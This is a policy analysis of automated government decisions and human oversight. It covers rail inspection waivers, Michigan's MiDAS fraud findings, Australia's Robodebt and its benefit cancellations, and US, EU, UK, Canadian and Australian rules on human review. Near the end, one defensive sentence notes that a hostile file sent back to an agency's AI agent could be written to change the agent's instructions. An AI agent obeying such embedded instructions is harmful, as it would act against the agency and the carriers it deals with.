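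### Derailments in Altoona, Toronto and Montana

Four trains derailed in 2026 on a Norfolk Southern line just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania. According to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), the union says the waiver began to apply to the line on 2 August. Two of the derailments came after that date, on 11 August and 23 October.

Norfolk Southern says it hasn't reduced visual inspections in the region and uses the sensors only as an addition. If that is true, the waiver can't have caused either derailment through a cut in inspections, and the line provides no evidence that such a cut is safe. Whether the sensors or the inspectors missed something depends on the cause of each derailment.

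A derailment in Toronto on 2 February 2026 showed the limits of visual inspection. A GO Transit commuter train came off the track near Union Station, with no reported injuries. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) describes the findings of Metrolinx, the agency that runs GO Transit. Screws were loose, missing or degraded across nine ties in a row, and the rail had shifted about 3.5 centimetres. Each plate at the site had two screws, although a new standard required four.

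The union says sensors aren't designed to check some parts of the track, including fastenings. Inspections in Toronto had been mainly visual, and Metrolinx found that looking at a screw can't reliably show how firmly it holds. It also found that annual geometry tests were too far apart to catch fastenings that deteriorated in between. The rail shifted 3.5 centimetres, more than 30 times the error in the sensors' gauge measurements, so more frequent tests might have caught the problem if the rail moved gradually. If it moved all at once under the train, a geometry test the day before might have found little wrong unless the test put enough weight on the track.

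The findings support running sensors more often, but not doing fewer visual inspections. An inspector who counted two screws where the standard required four could have reported the problem without any measuring equipment.

A more serious accident in Montana in 2021 involved failures of both kinds. An Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, killing three people and injuring 49 others. BNSF's waiver did not cover the line. *NTSB says track conditions caused fatal 2021 Empire Builder derailment* lists worn rail, a joint that moved up and down under passing trains, unstable ground and misaligned track among the causes.

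The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that more frequent automated inspection might have detected the problem. But it wrote that automated inspection "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track", according to FreightWaves' *NTSB*. The railroads can justifiably cite the first finding and the union the second.

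The investigators also found that the local inspector's workload had probably kept him from walking that stretch of track in time, according to NTSB's *Track Issues Led to Fatal Montana Train Derailment*. Fewer routine rides could give inspectors like him time to walk the line and examine its joints closely, which would also keep their skills in use. The railroads say they want to move inspectors to trouble spots this way, but FRA's conditions don't require them to spend the saved time on walking inspections or to keep the same number of inspectors.

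## What happened when fraud and debt decisions were issued without a person

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency issued tens of thousands of fraud findings without having a person check them. Australia did something similar with welfare debts from 2015 to 2019. By contrast, when a sensor reports a track defect, a railroad employee has to validate the reading before the repair deadline starts. The Michigan and Australian cases show what can go wrong when software takes money from people. They aren't evidence against Saini's proposal to give AI agents only "benign decisions", such as requesting documents. Michigan later re-examined its findings, including many that had gone to an investigator, so its records can be used to estimate roughly how much difference a person made.

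### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

Michigan's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's auditor had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired contractors to build the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). A state report said the system would operate "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

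MiDAS flagged claimants whose reports didn't match their employers' records and gave them ten days to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question quoted in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a ruling in a lawsuit over the system, asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan says the system reached these findings with "logic trees", fixed sequences of if-then rules.

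According to Midpage's case summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the questionnaire didn't explain what had caused the flag. A claimant who had gotten a job and stopped checking messages from the agency could be found to have committed fraud for missing one.

After a finding of fraud, the agency stopped any benefits, demanded repayment of what it had paid and added a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received $2,000 would owe $10,000. The system could then collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. Carr reports that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

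A mismatch can come from an employer's mistake, a claimant's mistake or a lie, and only the lie is fraud. MiDAS had no good way to tell them apart. An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence that someone meant to deceive the agency.

The state also gained from the penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund holding them grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The penalty income gave the state little financial reason to look for false accusations, though it doesn't show that anyone wanted them.

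### Thirteen weeks of wages

Many of the mismatches came from how the agency calculated weekly earnings. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported earnings by week. To compare the two, the agency divided the quarterly total by 13, the number of weeks in a quarter, and treated the result as what the person had earned each week.

Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses the job. The worker claims benefits of $300 a week for the other seven weeks and truthfully reports earning nothing. The employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, which averages $600 a week.

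| | Weeks 1 to 6 | Weeks 7 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages per week | $1,300 | $0 |
| Wages reported to claim benefits | No claim | $0 |
| Wages per week after averaging | $600 | $600 |

The worker now appears to have hidden $600 a week for seven weeks. If the system classifies this as fraud and treats all seven weeks of benefits as overpaid, the agency demands $2,100 back and adds an $8,400 penalty. The total of $10,500 is more than the worker earned in the quarter.

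Both the employer and the worker reported correctly. An official who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, because $7,800 divided by 13 is $600. To find the mistake, the official has to ask when the worker earned the money.

### The 93, 85 and 44 percent figures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93 percent of the time, comes from a 2016 review of only some of the cases. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) puts the number of cases reviewed at 22,000 and attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, though the unemployment agency described the work in its announcements as part of its own review.

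The agency finished a much larger review in August 2017, covering 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
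| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If the first 22,000 cases are all among the 40,195, the two results are consistent. About 20,500 of the first group were wrong, which leaves roughly 13,700 reversals among the other 18,200 cases, or about 75 percent. The 93 percent figure was probably accurate for the first review's cases, but 85 percent better describes the findings the computer made alone.

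The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The system had therefore detected many real overpayments but wrongly labeled them as fraud. In other cases, the agency could not show in which weeks the person had earned the wages. Some of those people may have lied, but the agency had no proof when it penalized them.

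Even so, a reversal rate of 85 percent is very high. If every reversal counts as an error, an official who dismissed all 40,195 findings without reading them would have been right more than five times out of six. Almost any reviewer would have improved on MiDAS, though in most systems a careless one might do more harm than good.

### What the investigators added

The data can't establish whether the investigators lowered the error rate from 85 percent to 44, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Investigators may have received stronger cases. If 44 percent of the fraud flags they received were unfounded and they approved every flag, the error rate would still be 44 percent.

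The investigators may also have done much better than the figures suggest. The review covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out any that investigators dismissed. Suppose they received 100 flags, 85 of them unfounded, the same share as in the computer's cases. If they dismissed 73 of the unfounded flags and none of the others, 27 findings would remain, and 12 of those (44 percent) would be wrong. The number of flags that investigators dismissed would help show which account is closer to the truth.

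The agency also seems to have changed how it grouped the cases. In May 2017 it counted just over 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and roughly 28,000 with some staff involvement. By August the number decided by the computer alone had almost doubled, and the number with staff involvement had fallen. The agency probably moved some cases from one group to the other, so staff may have done little in the cases counted as involving them.

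A 44 percent reversal rate is still terrible, however much the investigators helped. The agency notes that judges reversed or changed 41 percent of all its decisions that went to appeal in the year to September 2016. The two rates are not directly comparable, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, while nobody had appealed the findings in the review.

By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 fraud findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 percent. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain why so many were wrong.

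| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Cases (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| The claimant gave new information when contacted | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | 340 |
| An appeals body returned the case | 0.5% | 35 |

In nearly three-quarters of the reversals, staff had used the same averaged wages as the computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging. Without these reversals, the reversal rate would have been about 13 percent (1,924 of 14,454), assuming the agency had no other reason to reverse those cases. That is still a lot of false accusations, but it suggests that the averaging caused far more of them than the investigators' other mistakes did.

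Having more people approve averaged wages would not have helped much, because staff who believe averaging is the correct method will miss the fault however many cases they review.

The 15 percent in the second row are better evidence for keeping people involved. In about 1,000 cases, the agency reached the claimant and learned something that changed the result. An investigator with a phone and enough time could probably have learned many of these facts before the accusation.

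### How Robodebt averaged a year's income

Australia made the same mistake on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services proposed a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The government adopted it in the 2015 budget and started it that year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging and used it in a way that did not produce accurate results.

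The department took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights. It then compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. The scheme effectively assumed that earnings were stable all year, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the commission. Earnings often vary for students and people who don't work standard full-time hours.

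Suppose a student earns $13,000 in a year, all of it during five fortnights over the summer, and claims benefits only for the other 21. (These figures are invented, and all the Australian sums here are in Australian dollars.) Spread over all 26 fortnights, the income averages $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300, the student appears to have received $100 too much in each of the 21 fortnights. The department sends a bill for $2,100, though the student owes nothing.

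Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Suppose someone claims benefits all year, earns $600 in every second fortnight and doesn't report it. They are overpaid $150 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $1,950 in total. But their earnings average $300 a fortnight, so the calculation shows no debt.

An official could have prevented the student's bill by asking the employer for payslips before raising the debt. Robodebt let the department use the average in place of that evidence. An average doesn't show when someone worked, so people who disputed a debt had to find that information themselves. Someone billed in 2016 for 2010–11 might need payslips or bank statements that were more than five years old, and the employer might have closed since then. In effect, Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient.

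### The cost of Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average was at most about $4,300 per person. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people who didn't end up with an unlawful debt.

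The Robodebt scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government continued the scheme for almost three more years. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages.

The commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the commissioner called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". She was struck by how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

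In 2020 the government agreed to repay $751 million it had collected and pay $112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. After the commission's report, the people who had sued appealed to reopen that settlement. The government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of $548.5 million, which presumably includes legal and administrative costs.

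### Whether a reviewer could have cured an unlawful rule

The commission wrote that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. In the same passage, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it also blamed careless design and the suppression of concerns. Putting a person back into the process would have helped only if that person could do something about the averaging.

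An official whose job was to confirm the calculation would have approved the student's debt, because $13,000 divided by 26 is $500. An official who could demand payslips would have cancelled it, but by applying a different rule, under which the department needs evidence of what someone earned in each fortnight.

The department could probably have afforded to get and read payslips for each of the 400,000 people. If this took two hours per person, it would take 800,000 hours, or about 120 people working over the life of the scheme. At $50 an hour, it would cost $100 a case, which is very little compared with an average debt of $4,300. The government would have lost more money because checking the payslips would have eliminated many of the debts, and much of the money it expected to recover.

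Tribunal members outside the department did review individual debts. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that they struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. A tribunal could cancel only the debt before it, and the department kept sending other people the same kind of bill. Appeals can correct a faulty rule only if someone collects the results and has to act on them.

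The department could have found the fault before launch by checking very few cases. Even if only one debt in ten were wrong, checking 50 random files against payslips would have found at least one wrong debt more than 99 percent of the time. Green wants agencies to pass this kind of test before they use a system. The test would still need someone independent enough to publish a bad result, because the department had plenty of warnings by the end of 2016 and carried on.

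### When an official decided and the computer cancelled anyway

Another Australian case shows that a system can fail in this way even when an official is involved. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, job seekers on benefits must meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Those who repeatedly fail to do so can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have the payment cancelled. After a cancellation, they must reapply and go without payment for four weeks.

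Before cancelling a payment, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the agency to reduce or cancel the payment if there was no excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", so officials had to decide whether a cancellation was appropriate even when there was no excuse, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

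Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment immediately. The officials didn't consider the new question either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 985 cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, affecting 964 people, were unlawful. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, compared with 16 percent of people using the employment service.

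Citron would have predicted trouble here, since she would leave a decision to people whenever the law says an official "may" act. The agency didn't need to automate these cancellations for speed, because it made only about 36 a month. At an hour each, one person could have considered all 985 properly in less than a year.

The fault came from how the two agencies prepared for the new law. The employment department, which was responsible for the law, believed the amendment only reflected existing practice. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss it, but after a meeting it accepted that nothing needed to change.

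Quality checks missed the fault because the people doing them shared the assumption behind it and looked for decisions that broke the rules as the agencies understood them. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, about three of them after it had received draft legal advice.

By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,964, or about $1,445 each, roughly what a job seeker would get in four weeks. The Ombudsman found the approach unfair, partly because people who wanted to claim for other losses had to track down old records. Robodebt had also required people to supply the evidence after the government made a mistake.

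In December 2025 the government promised that human decision-makers would consider things like domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before any cancellation for failing to meet the requirements, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In August 2026, the department's head said that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until the human review was in place, probably in early 2027 (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). On 26 October 2026, the department resumed two other kinds of decision, including cancellations for people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of being told to.

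Adding officials will work only if they know enough about the person whose case they are deciding. The Ombudsman found that employment service providers, the outside organisations that deal with job seekers directly, gave Services Australia too little information for its investigations. An official who can't see that a job seeker is homeless has no reason to make an exception, even with the power to do so.

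### Michigan's later safeguards

Michigan stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. A 2016 state law required this. The version of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936) in force until an amendment took effect in July 2026 barred the agency from finding fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent had to examine the facts and independently decide that the violation was wilful or intentional.

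This is stronger than the bans on "solely" automated decisions that Green criticises, because it tells the employee what to do. It addresses the largest group of reversals, in which people had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. But it would not by itself have stopped the averaging, since an employee could examine an averaged wage and believe that the claimant had hidden it.

A 2017 legal settlement dealt with the averaging more directly. The agency agreed to keep collecting wage records that let it match wages to particular weeks, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). It also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, and to wait for the result of an appeal before collecting money. Weekly records correct the facts for every claimant, whether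 or not a person reviews the case. The delay in collection limits the damage when both the software and the reviewer are wrong.

Compensation took much longer. The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but people who had lost homes or jobs because of the accusations wanted more than their own money back. In January 2024, more than eight years after the agency turned off the automated findings, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them. That averaged about $6,700 each before any legal fees.

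Michigan is now using AI in another benefits programme. Michigan Advance reports that David Knezek, an official at the state's health department, told legislators in March 2026 that staff had begun using an AI tool to read food-assistance cases line by line before the state pays out. Staff can check only a small share of cases by hand, while the tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI, can scan them all and flag those most likely to contain a payment error. The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

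On paper, this is a much better arrangement than MiDAS because the tool flags a discrepancy and a person has to decide what it means. The department also uses software to read documents such as pay stubs, which can show when someone earned the money. If the tool uses those dates, it has the information that quarterly averages left out.

Still, Knezek said the tool would help staff target the cases "most likely for fraud", although he had been describing payment errors. MiDAS had also treated discrepancies as fraud. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on benefits, asked how well the state had tested the tool. She also warned that reviewers who don't understand its limits will defer to it too much.

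A new federal law gives the state a financial reason to act on the flags. States must now pay part of the cost of food assistance based on how often they make payment errors, but wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't count as an error. A caseworker who is unsure about a flagged case can keep the state's error rate down by refusing it. Michigan would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals and count the wrong ones to find out whether this is happening.

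## Who answers for an automated decision in law

Michigan law now requires an employee of the state's unemployment agency to decide that a person acted on purpose before the agency can accuse them of fraud. Few laws specify so precisely what an official must decide. The main US federal policy doesn't require a person to approve each case in advance, even for serious decisions. European Union law generally requires a person to take part in serious decisions unless a statute allows otherwise. Britain dropped most of that requirement in 2025.

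### The US rules on high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, set the rules for AI use at most federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memorandum's strictest duties apply to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, safety, or access to jobs and critical government services. The effect can be on a person or a company.

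Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services, deciding whether someone keeps a benefit, and imposing penalties on claimants. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why the use doesn't meet the definition.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that compares it with the existing process, describes the data and considers the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and, "when appropriate", give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

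This resembles the institutional oversight that Green wants, but without public approval. Human oversight must be "suitable" for the use, which could allow a human on the loop. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm and cannot practicably wait for someone's approval.

The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. MiDAS made its fraud findings with if-then rules, so probably none of these duties would apply to a federal copy of it, even if it caused the same harm.

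### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact AI or safely stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results from 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but according to its own inventory, nobody had completed the independent review.

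The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the new label may well be right. But each agency classifies its own systems, and its chief AI officer has to give OMB the reasons for rebutting a presumption of high impact only if OMB asks.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy didn't classify as high-impact. Reclassifying a system as not high-impact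 removes every requirement, so an agency that can do that has little reason to seek a waiver.

Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but an opt-out would not suit a test of fraud detection because a chameleon carrier would presumably use it.

OMB has also issued narrower guidance. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, and its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers contracts for large language models. DOT's August 2026 policy lists 30 national policies and directives as references, and none has AI agents in its title.

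### How a reviewer can take AI outside the rules

AI can be high-impact under M-25-21 whether or not a person oversees the decision, but how well that person reviews the AI's output can affect whether the AI is a "principal basis" for the decision. Scott Kupor (2026), director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, addresses this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. In his view, AI is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. If officials simply ratify what the AI produced, it is a principal basis, even though a person formally approved the decision.

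Kupor wrote only about hiring, and his views are not official OMB rulings, although OPM consulted OMB. He wants agencies to use more AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that, in OPM's view, AI that helps evaluate applicants likely doesn't need the extra scrutiny.

If other agencies adopted this reading, they could either have a person make an independent decision or let the AI decide and follow the rules on testing, monitoring and appeals. That is a reasonable choice to offer, but an agency might overestimate its reviewers and end up with neither protection.

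Kupor wants the official's own conclusion in the file and wants the agency to check a sample of the AI's work for accuracy. Neither of these, nor the rate at which officials agree with the AI, shows whether officials notice its mistakes. Independent review also limits how much time AI can save, because Kupor expects the official to consider the entire application package.

### How the Transportation Department applies the rules

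Under DOT's (2025) plan for complying with M-25-21, an agency within the department, such as FMCSA, first assesses whether its own system is high-impact. The department's chief data and AI officer makes the final determination, after consulting a committee of safety, rights and security experts if the system might be high-impact. The agency can appeal to a board chaired by the deputy secretary.

A high-impact system can't go into production until the officer and the committee have approved its impact assessment and risk plan. If it later falls below the minimum standards, the officer directs the department's chief product and technology officer to suspend it. (Saini has that title for several DOT units, including FMCSA.)

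FMCSA would also have to maintain an alternative process that doesn't depend on AI. This is easy if the AI examines carriers that nobody examines now, because the agency can go back to what it did before. It is much harder if the agency has replaced its staff with the AI. The requirement therefore fits Saini's argument about unexamined carriers better than Rojas's argument about lost employees.

DOT's 2026 policy is stricter than M-25-21 in requiring an employee to validate results used for a "final DOT action document". But the chief data and AI officer can waive the policy for a "compelling business reason", which sounds easier to show than an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The policy's effective date is also unclear, because DOT gives it as "JULY XX, 2026".

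DOT's retention policy could make it harder for a carrier to challenge a decision. DOT will destroy generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have moved them into a recordkeeping system. A carrier that fails its safety audit has 90 days to appeal, and by the time it does, the evidence of how the AI judged its documents could be gone.

The public can't easily tell how far DOT has complied. In April 2026 FedScoop named it among the departments that had not posted an updated inventory of AI uses. The catalogue entry for what DOT (2026) now calls its "Super Intelligence" inventory was modified on 22 October, but it still gives the period covered as 1 October to 15 November 2025, months before the deadline.

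### An agent that requests documents and one that suspends carriers

An agent that asks carriers for their insurance papers is probably not high-impact, because a request alone takes nothing away from anyone. It could become high-impact if the agency treated a failure to reply as a violation. If software revoked a carrier's registration for missing a deadline to reply, like the one for answering a demand for corrective action, the agent's request would be part of a decision to close a business. MiDAS similarly treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud. FMCSA could avoid this by having an official decide what to do about each carrier that doesn't reply.

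If the agent writes only to carriers it suspects of fraud, FMCSA might have to presume that the agent is high-impact unless the agency documents why it isn't.

An agent that suspends carriers is almost certainly high-impact. M-25-21 would still let it act without approval in each case if FMCSA had done the tests and the assessment, provided suitable oversight and offered an appeal. But DOT's policy would probably require an employee to validate each suspension first.

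Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a registration counts as a licence, so an agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend the registration. The agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. An AI agent could send the notice, and the Act doesn't explicitly require a person to read the reply. But a court can set aside a decision that the agency can't justify, and the fact that a model flagged the company would be a poor justification.

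These laws matter to the carrier because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. The official who signed the impact assessment answers to the agency, and the agency must answer to the carrier under other laws, even if it bought the software from a vendor.

M-25-21 classifies AI by the decisions it affects. This fits agents poorly, because an agent with access to too many systems can do damage while performing a harmless task. The FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes classifying AI by what it can reach and change. The lowest level covers AI that only advises. The middle level covers agents that take reversible actions within tight limits, and the highest covers those that run code in production, alter important records, make decisions with legal consequences or communicate externally without review.

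On this scale, Saini's document-requesting agent would be at the highest level, along with an agent that suspends carriers, because both write to outsiders without review. That seems too strict for a standard letter. The highest level makes more sense if the agent can also open files that carriers send back, since a hostile file could be written to change the agent's instructions. The agency would then need strong isolation and monitoring, which M-25-21 doesn't specifically require for an agent that isn't high-impact.

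### When European law counts a decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need such a law, and its own AI officer can't waive the restriction.

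The right under Article 22 belongs to people, not companies. If FMCSA were a European agency, an incorporated trucking firm could not use it to challenge a suspension, but a driver who ran a truck under his own name might be able to.

Green objects to the word "solely" because a token reviewer may be enough to escape the rule. European data protection authorities try to prevent this with guidelines that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

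The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The customer could not then get a proper explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have to give one.

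A European benefits agency that buys fraud scores from a contractor could be in the same position as the bank. Cases are harder to judge when staff follow the score often but not always. The Pennsylvania hotline's screeners, for example, departed from about a third of the "mandatory" labels, and it is unclear whether a court would say they drew strongly on the score. Kupor's question, what in fact justified the decision, is similar to the court's. In the US, however, heavy reliance on the score triggers duties to test and monitor, while in the EU it may make the decision unlawful unless an exception applies.

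The EU's AI Act instead requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act treats software that decides who can get public benefits as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses does not obviously include licensing trucking companies.

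Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a claimant has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

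### The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reverses the default in Article 22 by letting organisations make significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can add detail by regulation.

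The Act still sets tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A disability claim nearly always includes medical details, so a benefits office has less freedom to automate than a parking authority.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to the federal government, sets the human role according to a system's impact level. A department answers a questionnaire about its system and gets a level from I to IV, based partly on how serious the effects are and how easily the department could reverse them. The system can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Canada's visa software similarly leaves refusals, the decisions that do the most harm, to officers.

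The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so a Canadian department can't avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer, however good the reviewer is. This avoids the problem in Kupor's reading, in which an agency that overestimates its staff also escapes the duty to test its software. But a Canadian department assesses its own system, and if it underestimated the harm, it could rate the system at level II and have no person making the final decision.

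Australia has laws on automated decisions for particular government programmes. Its social security law, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. This makes the department head legally responsible, but doesn't require anyone to look at the case. The Robodebt commission recommended a general legal framework for automated government decisions, and the government agreed to develop one and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions with significant effects. The change doesn't give people a right to have a human review those decisions.

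| Rules | Must a person decide first? | Must a person be available afterwards? | What makes involvement meaningful? | Who can make exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | No | Yes, "when appropriate" | No general definition; for hiring, OPM looks for independent judgement | The agency's chief AI officer |
| EU, Article 22 | Usually, if the effects are significant | Yes under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise the authorising law sets the safeguards | Authority and competence to change the result | EU or national lawmakers |
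| EU, Article 14 | No, apart from remote biometric identification | Not under this article | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | EU lawmakers |
| UK, 2025 Act | Only for some decisions using sensitive data | Yes | Partly defined; ministers can add detail | Parliament |
| Canada, directive | Yes, at levels III and IV | Departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, which issues the directive |
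| Australia, current law | No general rule | Through ordinary appeal rights | No general definition | Parliament |

The last column may matter most to an agency that wants to remove its reviewers. A US agency's own chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices, while a European agency needs authorisation for a solely automated decision from lawmakers, who must debate it in public. That debate makes it harder to remove reviewers simply because the agency is short of staff, though it doesn't guarantee a good law.

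### Whether a later appeal can replace approval in advance

M-25-21 and the UK Act both rely heavily on review after the decision, which saves staff time but helps only people who ask for it and can wait for the outcome.

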